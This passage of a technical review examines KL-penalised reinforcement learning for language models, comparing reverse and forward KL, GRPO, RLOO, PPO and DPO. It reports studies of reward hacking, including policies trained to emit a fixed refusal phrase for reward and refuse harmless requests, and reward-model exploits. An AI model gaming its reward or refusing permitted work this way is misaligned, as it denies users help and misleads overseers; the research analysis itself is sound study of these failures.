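Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence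 of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

So these two reward models probably don't pose the danger the theorem describes. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a low divergence exist, and training might never reach them. A bounded reward such as exact match rules out the catastrophic version but still allows ordinary exploits, which don't require a heavy tail.

### Reverse and forward KL

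The standard penalty averages over the trained policy's own responses, a quantity known as the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two policies and averages over the reference's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Only forward KL becomes infinite when a policy gives zero probability to some of the reference's responses. This motivates a common intuition that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", so the policy settles on a few good answers, while forward KL is "mass-covering", so the policy keeps all of them.

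Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply this intuition to training with verifiable rewards. This training often makes a model more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts (pass@k). They argue that the reverse KL penalty speeds up the narrowing, and find that removing it doesn't help either. With a reverse KL penalty or none, their trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

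Their alternative applies a forward KL penalty only on prompts that the starting model already answers almost perfectly, using one saved correct response for each. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO. But the method also changes which prompts get a penalty and trains the model on its own saved correct answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from switching to forward KL.

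GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the intuition itself. It comes from fitting a simple curve, such as a single bell, to a target with several humps. A flexible model can match the whole target whichever divergence it minimises, so what matters is the shape of the target. With a forward penalty the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the three responses from before, the two penalties give the following probabilities for A, B and C.

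| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 / 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.14 / 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.81 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 / under 0.001 / over 0.999 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.96 |

At these settings, the forward penalty gives the likely exploit, C, more probability than the reverse penalty does, except at the smallest β, where C takes nearly all the probability under both. The same β doesn't represent the same strength under the two penalties, so the rows don't compare them on equal terms. The forward penalty keeps some probability on every reference response. As β falls, A's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially as it does under the reverse penalty. This guards against forgetting, but it preserves bad answers along with good ones, and A even ends up more likely than B, which scores higher.

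*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under a forward KL penalty, all strategies except the best-scoring one together keep at most β times their total probability under the reference, divided by the gap between the best reward and the next best. For C at β = 0.1, that is $0.1\times0.99/2$, or about 5%. A forward penalty therefore doesn't keep the policy diverse when β is small and one strategy scores clearly higher than the rest.

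### Why tied answers still collapse

Rewards for mathematics or code usually give every correct answer the same score. The reward term in the ratio rule is then zero, so two correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever the value of β. The same holds for the forward penalty. If the reference produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer solution more common relative to the other, but the formula doesn't predict that it will vanish either.

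In practice, a policy trained with a KL penalty often collapses to one answer even when others earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several coefficients and seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes such collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

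That attribution is too strong for this experiment. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum, because the optimal policy never prefers the answer that was less likely at the start. The runs that settled on 1 also went past the optimum, unless the starting model almost never said 2. The objective accounts for the initial lean towards 1, but the rest must come from something in the training.

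d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose a feedback loop, which starts as in the earlier example of one-search and two-search answers: the more common solution receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. A solution that becomes rare hardly ever appears in a batch, and its expected contribution to the update approaches zero, which makes the collapse hard to reverse. In their analysis, equal rewards alone don't favour concentration. It comes from the optimisation.

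Two other papers propose different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure, so it needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal policy exactly. When β is small, the objective depends almost entirely on giving valid answers, which the model can easily do by always repeating one. A penalty meant to preserve the reference's diversity can then lead towards a policy that has lost nearly all of it. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction, but a network with billions of parameters can surely represent "1 or 2, in the starting proportions", so the feedback loop explains that experiment better.

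It also suggests how both sides of the dispute over forward KL could be right. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy that perfect optimisation would reach. In Li and colleagues' method, the forward penalty uses responses saved from the starting model, so the update keeps reinforcing answers that the current policy has stopped sampling. An ordinary reverse penalty uses only the current policy's samples, so it gives no signal about answers that never appear in them. The benefit may therefore come more from this rehearsal of saved responses, which Li and colleagues emphasise, than from the shape of the optimal policy under forward KL.

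GX-Chen and colleagues address this problem by giving a good but unlikely answer just enough extra reward to cancel its disadvantage under the reference policy, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With this change, the policy produced the two numbers about equally often in many runs on the 1-or-2 task.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers have to estimate the penalty from samples, and they put the estimate in one of two places. They can subtract it from the reward, so that each sampled response scores $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ and the policy-gradient update treats this score like any other reward. On average, this update follows the gradient of $J_\beta$, which includes the reverse KL.

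The alternative is to add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it with the samples held fixed. An estimator that is correct on average can then give a useless gradient. For example, $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ averages to the reverse KL over the policy's samples, but its gradient for each sample, $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, averages to zero, so on average the penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference.

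GRPO implementations commonly use a different estimator, $\rho-1-\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. It also averages to the reverse KL, but differentiating it gives

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,(1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

which is the gradient of the *forward* KL. (Programs apply this token by token, and the result assumes fresh samples from the current policy.) This agrees with a remark by GX-Chen and colleagues that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident.

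An accidental forward penalty lacks the benefit of rehearsal. Suppose training has cut a response's probability from 30% to 0.01%. Its $\rho$ is 3,000, so sampling it once would produce a huge corrective update. But it appears only once in 10,000 samples on average, and until it does, the program doesn't detect the drop.

The rule that doubling the reward equals halving β also depends on where the penalty is placed. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so if the penalty is in the loss, doubling the reward changes nothing. This division also makes the balance between reward and penalty vary by prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.22 on one it solves 5% of the time, so the same β restrains the policy less than half as strongly on the harder prompt. Two papers that both report β =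 0.01 may have applied quite different penalties.

### Sweeping the coefficient

The experiments that vary β are small, and they don't point to a value that works everywhere.

In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues compared PPO with their own method, SuperHF, on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. SuperHF samples several responses, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains on it with a KL penalty. In hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the PPO-based runs diverged. Reward increased over training in only 15% of the PPO-based runs, compared with 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. The sweeps varied several settings, so the failures can't all be attributed to the KL coefficient β. In SuperHF, the penalty substantially improved overall performance. It lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs were to one another.

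Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a more recent sweep that includes a gold reward. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to write summaries using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The gold reward came from a large reward model that stood in for the true objective. This model also labelled the preference pairs for a small proxy reward model, which supplied the training reward. They tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

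With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At 0.01, the final policy beat human-written summaries 21.0% of the time according to the gold model, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three seeds, compared with 15.7% before RL. The policy still over-optimised at this setting, as the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then declined. The sweep ends at 0.01, so it doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have done better.

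Ono and colleagues designed SignCert-PO to work alongside the KL penalty. For each response, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model that would flip the sign of the advantage, and it gives less weight to responses whose advantage flips sign easily. With β at 0.01, the win rate rose to 60.0%. With β at 0.001, SignCert-PO collapsed as well, so it didn't replace the penalty.

The measurements show that divergence alone is a poor guide to safety, because the proxy reward can be less accurate for one policy than for another equally far from the reference. As the ordinary policy moved away from its reference, the proxy's accuracy at ranking its responses fell towards 50%, which is chance level. Under SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed at around 60%, and it was higher than under Dr. GRPO at every level of divergence.

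d'Aliberti and colleagues ran the widest of these sweeps and measured diversity as well as success. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO at six coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3, on tasks where an automatic check identifies both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. Their diversity measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. They compared the penalty with a replay method, which saves one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. Two tasks gave opposite results at β = 0.3:

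| Task | Method | Pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan (planning under constraints) | KL penalty | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR (algebra by different routes) | KL penalty | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

In the paper's main comparison, Dr. GRPO without replay finished with a diversity of 0.000 on both tasks. On PantryPlan, the strong penalty prevented that collapse and also gave slightly higher success than replay. The starting model already had a diversity of 0.91 on that task, and the penalised policy kept it, as expected under the ratio rule when correct answers tie. On MathIR, the same coefficient increased diversity a little but eliminated most of the success. In a third task, graph colouring, replay gave a better balance between diversity and success than any coefficient tried.

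The tilting formula suggests a reason for the difference. With rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 28. That is enough if the reference is right fairly often, but if it's right once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy is right only 2.7% of the time and has about a 20% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. A strong penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the reference even when the reference is bad. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising β kept more diversity but lowered pass@8, averaged over the three tasks where they could measure the starting diversity.

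### Penalising the gradient instead

These difficulties all arise partly because the KL penalty ties the policy to a particular reference. Gradient regularisation drops the reference and penalises the size of the objective's gradient, so that training favours flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change the reward. This is meant to make the policy rely less on narrow quirks of the reward model.

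A gradient penalty and a KL penalty restrain different things. Suppose a policy stores a separate adjustable score for each of A, B and C and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of average reward with respect to a response's score is that response's probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. When C has almost all the probability, all these derivatives are close to zero, so complete collapse onto the exploit is as flat as a policy can be. A gradient penalty therefore does not discourage this collapse, whereas the KL penalty for it is about 4.6 (the logarithm of 100). Any protection from gradient regularisation must come from a link between flatness and reward accuracy in large networks, which this three-response model lacks.

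## Do PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE learn different behaviour from the same reward?

PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE are different algorithms for turning rewards into policy updates. With the same reward and penalty, they often reach similar scores if each has enough training and tuning. After a short run, their scores can differ widely, and one policy may have fully learned a behaviour that another has only partly learned.

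### Four update rules

Suppose the policy samples $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a prompt $x$, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$. The basic update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$. The algorithms calculate it differently:

$$\text{REINFORCE: } A_i=r_i-b,\qquad \text{RLOO: } A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,\qquad \text{GRPO: } A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

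Here $b$ is a baseline such as a running average of past rewards, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

PPO gives each token its own advantage, using a value function $V$ that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Without discounting, the usual estimate is

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda A_{t+1},\qquad \delta_t=r_{t+1}+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written so far and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose $V$ is 0.5 before a search and 0.9 after it, and the final answer earns 1. Treating the search as one action and the answer as another, $\lambda=0$ gives the search an advantage of 0.4 and the answer 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the search gets 0.5. RLOO and GRPO would give both the same advantage. PPO's finer division of credit is only as good as its value function, and when $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in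 that function can push the policy in the wrong direction.

PPO and GRPO also clip. They maximise

$$\min\left(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the current probability of the sampled text divided by its probability when the policy produced it. Programs usually apply this token by token.

### What each part changes

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the average update, as these groups of four show:

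| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 5, −1, −1, −1 | 6, −2, −2, −2 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 5, 1, −1, −1 | 5.33, 0, −2.67, −2.67 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1.5 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, −0.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Within each row the two sets of advantages are proportional, so on a single prompt RLOO and GRPO push the policy in the same direction. They differ in how they weight prompts relative to each other. The extreme score in the second row makes RLOO's advantages six times as large as in the first, while GRPO's stay the same. In the last row GRPO gives a half-point difference as much weight as it gave a six-point difference. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the effect of large reward differences and increases the effect of small ones.

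For a reward of 0 or 1 and large groups, this amounts to a different objective. If $p$ is the chance of success on a prompt, RLOO increases the average of $p$ and GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Suppose the policy can improve from 50% to 60% on one prompt or from 5% to 12% on another, but not both. The first is better under RLOO, because $p$ rises by 0.10 rather than 0.07, but the second is better under GRPO, because $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises by 0.26 rather than 0.20. A policy that succeeds on every prompt is optimal under both, so the choice of objective matters only when improving on one prompt means improving less on another.

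Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the update stops raising a good token's probability once it has grown by 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, when $\rho$ is 1, so it matters only if training takes several steps on the same batch. A token with a probability of one in a million needs about 76 successive rises of 20% to become nearly certain, though a single step can overshoot the limit. Clipping can therefore slow the spread of a rare response, whether it is an exploit or a real improvement.

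### A refusal worth five points

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three algorithms to train Qwen3-VL models, which take an image and a question, on a reward that was deliberately easy to exploit. The training data mixed harmless and risky requests. For both kinds, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and, according to the paper's main description, any other response earned −1. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was a hack, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic answer.

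The algorithms were GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that normally clips increases and decreases in probability at different limits. Across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the judge found hacking in 48–53% of GRPO's responses and 67–68% of RLOO's. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. On harmless requests, the 8-billion-parameter RLOO policy gave a worse answer than the pre-RL model 86.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for DAPO.

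Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a developer doesn't trust the reward. They say its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards and slows both convergence and exploitation. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO did reach a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

If that explanation is right, GRPO may have been moving towards the same policy as the other two algorithms, with further to go. The phrase earns the most reward on every prompt, so there is no trade-off between prompts and all three algorithms favour the same policy. The KL penalty is too weak to preserve the good answers. The next-best kind of response, a refusal worded differently, earned +1, which is 4 points less than the phrase. At the study's β of 0.04, that gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of the phrase by about $e^{100}$. When some responses in a group contain the phrase, GRPO's division by the standard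 deviation makes the penalty two or three times stronger relative to the reward, but the optimal policy would still refuse nearly every time.

The runs were also short, with 8,000 sampled responses in total (two passes over 500 prompts, eight responses each). RLOO may already have reached its maximum score. The judge's instructions exempt proper refusals of risky requests, so a policy that always gave the phrase should score roughly the share of harmless requests in the test set. RLOO's nearly constant 67–68% looks like that maximum, though the paper doesn't report the share.

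The size of RLOO's advantages doesn't fully explain its speed. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the advantages by a constant mostly has no effect. GRPO's penalty is stronger relative to its advantages, and that may matter as much. RLOO also had its penalty in the reward, while GRPO presumably kept it in the loss, so the comparison changed two things at once.

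Speed alone doesn't obviously explain DAPO's result either, since its hacking rate fell with model size while the other two barely changed. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's result to its separate clipping limits, but they list a single clip range of 0.2, which suggests the limit was the same in both directions. They don't report seeds, the number of update steps or separate tuning for each algorithm, and all three used the same learning rate. With 500 test responses, each percentage has a sampling error of about 2 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between RLOO and GRPO but large enough that the order of GRPO and DAPO at 8 billion parameters is uncertain.

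Besides the +5 and −1, the reward included a length penalty. According to the appendix, a response lost half a point for every five words beyond the first fifteen, so a helpful 100-word answer scored −9.5. Cutting it to fifteen words gained 8.5 points, more than the 6 points gained by then replacing it with the phrase. Some of what the judge called hacking may therefore have been terse, generic answers from policies still learning to produce the phrase.

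A fairer test would compare the algorithms at equal reward, or train each one until its reward stopped rising. If GRPO hacked less at the same reward, it would give some protection. If it didn't, stopping RLOO earlier would give the same protection, and GRPO would learn from a good reward just as slowly as it learns to hack.

The rest of the study kept GRPO and changed the reward, which gives a scale for judging the algorithm's effect. The first reward scored only whether the model refused or answered. Refusing a risky request earned 3 and answering it earned −3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it earned −1.5. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy maximises this reward by refusing whenever the probability that a request is risky exceeds one third. In the basic training set, 36% of requests were risky, so a policy that couldn't distinguish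 them from harmless ones would do best by always refusing.

Under this reward, the judged hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, as expected if larger models tell the requests apart better. A second reward, which also scored answers on matching words in a reference answer, lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. The drop of about 17 points at 2 billion parameters is similar to the gap between RLOO and GRPO on the refusal phrase, but the two results are only roughly comparable because the reward and test data differed.

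### How much reward the algorithms leave behind

Comparing algorithms with one another doesn't show whether any of them is close to the best possible policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a way to estimate that limit without training anything.

Their result follows from the tilting formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

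$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Averaging this over the optimal policy, averaging it again over the reference, and subtracting gives the best possible gain in reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right].$$

This is exact, but it refers to the optimal policy, which nobody has. The way round this is to draw $n$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and give each a weight

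$$w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\beta)}.$$

The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain. The matching divergence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i-\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\exp(r_i/\beta)\right).$$

Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces a curve of the most reward attainable at each divergence. With β = 1 and exact probabilities instead of samples, the calculation for the earlier responses A, B and C gives a gain of 0.50 at a divergence of 0.30, matching the table for that example.

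The method can only reweight responses that are in the sample. If an exploit has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, a sample of 100 responses misses it 37% of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that samples of 10 or 100 underestimated the limit, while samples of 1,000 and 10,000 gave nearly the same curve over most of the range.

They compared the limit with best-of-N, GRPO and PPO on two tasks. In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond safely to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. In the summarisation task, Pythia 1B learned to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of divergences the estimate covers.

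| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-N | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N stayed close to the limit at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after a sweep of their hyperparameters. (The best PPO figure for summaries comes from a noisy run that the main comparison left out. The best smooth run gained 0.187.)

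At the largest divergences, the estimated limit agrees with best-of-N partly because of how the estimator works. As β approaches zero, the estimator puts all its weight on the highest-scoring response in the sample, which is best-of-10,000 when there are 10,000 samples. The largest divergence it can represent is log 10,000, or 9.21, and the safety curve stops at 9.14. The true limit at these divergences could be higher than the estimate, which would put PPO and GRPO further below it. The agreement at smaller divergences is more informative.

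Best-of-N probably does well because it changes a response's probability only according to its reward's rank, so, like the optimal policy, it preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal reward. RL can change those relative probabilities by chance, which moves the policy further from the reference without increasing reward. The mode collapse described earlier is therefore one likely reason trained policies fall short of the limit, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test this.

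The same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the gain, so if it overrates an exploit, the curve overstates the gain. A policy near the limit therefore isn't necessarily better. Best-of-N has to generate N responses for every prompt, and the compute this takes at N = 10,000 is one reason to train a policy instead.

### Different algorithms, similar endpoints

The strongest evidence that the choice of algorithm can make little difference comes from experiments that remove most of the differences between algorithms. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They used each batch for a single update, so clipping had no effect, and omitted the KL penalty. GRPO and RLOO then differed only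 in how they calculated advantages.

After 768 updates, GRPO solved 40.6% of the test problems in one attempt and RLOO solved 41.0%. In sixteen attempts, they solved 57.6% and 58.8% respectively. With 403 test problems, these differences are too small to show which algorithm is better. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changed these scores very little, though the programs themselves may have differed. These runs sampled about 786,000 responses, nearly a hundred times as many as the refusal experiment.

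With a second reward, which gave partial credit for the share of tests passed, the algorithm affected the speed of learning much more than the final score. This reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but the advantage faded, and the early speed-up was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation amplifies small differences between partly correct programs when full solutions are scarce. The final one-attempt scores with this reward were 40.9% for GRPO and 40.8% for RLOO.

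Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a method that looks quite different. Their algorithm, KLQ, learns the value of each next token and builds the policy into that value:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s).$$

It then reduces the squared difference between this value and an estimate of the reward still to come, including the KL penalty. Training the values also changes the policy, because the policy is part of the formula.

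In experiments with Pythia 1B on summaries and dialogue, Brown and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and plotted final reward against final divergence. PPO and KLQ traced much the same curve, with differences that looked like noise. Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The proof assumes that each update solves its objective exactly, which a few gradient steps on a neural network don't do. It still gives a reason to expect similar results from the two algorithms, even though their loss functions look very different.

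Policies that reach a similar reward at a similar divergence don't necessarily produce similar text. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's outputs at every coefficient on both tasks. However, the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, with each pair of outputs shown in both orders, and even the 80% intervals were wide. Brown and colleagues also lacked the compute for many repeated runs, so the preference justifies a closer look but isn't yet evidence that KLQ is a better algorithm.

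### Why the rankings disagree

Other experiments show large gaps. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training language-model agents on tasks that take many turns, GRPO performed far better than REINFORCE++. But in the search experiments, plain REINFORCE scored about the same as GRPO.

Methods called REINFORCE can use different baselines. The version in the search experiments used five responses to the same question for its baseline, which makes it close to RLOO. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages across the whole batch. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with 10%. The batch average is 0.5, so before rescaling, a success gets an advantage of 0.5 on either kind. With a separate baseline for each prompt, a success gets about 0.1 on an easy prompt and 0.9 on a hard one. Both baselines give roughly the right update on average, but the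 shared one is noisier, especially when tasks vary widely in difficulty. GRPO, which uses a separate baseline for each prompt, could therefore perform better in AgentGym-RL without being better than every form of REINFORCE.

Tuning can matter more than the algorithm. In the safety sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the gains ranged from 1.886 to 2.117 for GRPO and from 0.918 to 2.084 for PPO. A researcher who tried one setting for each could easily have found GRPO far ahead, but the best GRPO and PPO runs differed by only 0.033. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909, a difference about six times that gap. On summaries, GRPO's lead was larger, at 0.068, and exceeded the 0.028 variation among five GRPO runs with the same listed settings.

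Rankings can also change with model size. DAPO hacked about as often as RLOO at 2 billion parameters and about as often as GRPO at 8 billion. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a comparison of 51 algorithms cited by Yao and colleagues, also found that rankings reversed with scale. A result from one small model is therefore weak evidence about a larger one, particularly if the runs ended while the reward was still rising.

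## Does DPO reach the policy that reinforcement learning would reach?

DPO and RL with a KL penalty have the same optimum in theory. In practice, DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs often ends at a worse policy than RL does, even when both start from the same preferences.

### From the tilted reference to a loss on pairs

RLHF starts by turning preferences into a reward. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

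$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. RL then trains the policy to maximise that reward minus the KL penalty.

DPO merges the two steps. It starts from the rearranged tilting formula, in which a response's reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus $\beta\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss for each pair, with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$:

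$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, the fitted reward gap is log 3. With β = 0.1, RL then multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. In DPO, the policy's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between A and B is also log 3, which gives the same odds.

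Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this agreement holds for any number of pairs. Their proof assumes perfect optimisation, reward models and policies that can express the same rewards, and a policy class that contains the optimum.

However, the coefficient β works differently in the two methods. In RL, it scales a penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference model, which is estimated from the policy's current samples. In DPO, β is a constant inside a classification loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the implicit reward separates the two responses. The DPO loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on responses outside the data.

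### When the preference model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose raters with different tastes together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so DPO and RL on the fitted reward model both keep the reference policy's probability ratios between the three responses. A wrong preference model can therefore lead both methods to the same policy, even though that policy doesn't match what the raters want. The methods reach different policies if RL uses a reward that doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, such as a direct test of correctness.

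Unanimous labels cause more trouble for DPO than for RL. If A wins every comparison with B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. In theory, a reward model fitted to these labels has the same problem, but developers stop training it at a finite gap, and RL then weighs that gap against the KL penalty. With DPO, developers have to control both the fit to the labels and the distance from the reference by choosing when to stop training.

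### Responses that no pair mentions

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses. The reference policy produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. The data contains only one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. RL with a KL penalty can move all the probability to the first response. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two, so a policy that gives the first a probability of 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 also minimises it. Xu, Fu and colleagues use the example to prove that the solutions RL can produce are a proper subset of those DPO can produce.

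This example is consistent with the equivalence theorem because it works only if the reference gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every response some probability, however small. Some reward model that fits the single pair perfectly would then score the third response very highly, and RL on that reward model would end at the same odd policy. The data don't determine the third response's reward under either method, so the practical difference is in how each kind of training sets that reward.

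*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, in which two responses are compared twice and each wins once. Any policy that keeps their probabilities in the original ratio minimises the DPO loss. If the reference probabilities are 0.495 for each of these responses and 0.01 for a third that appears in neither pair, a policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 has the same loss as the reference. With β at 0.1, RL would converge to that policy only if the reward model scored the third response about 0.85 above the others, and nothing in the data supports such a score. If the policy drifted towards the third response anyway, RL would sample that response, score it and apply the KL penalty.

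Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. Both methods used the same preference data, which covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncovered responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

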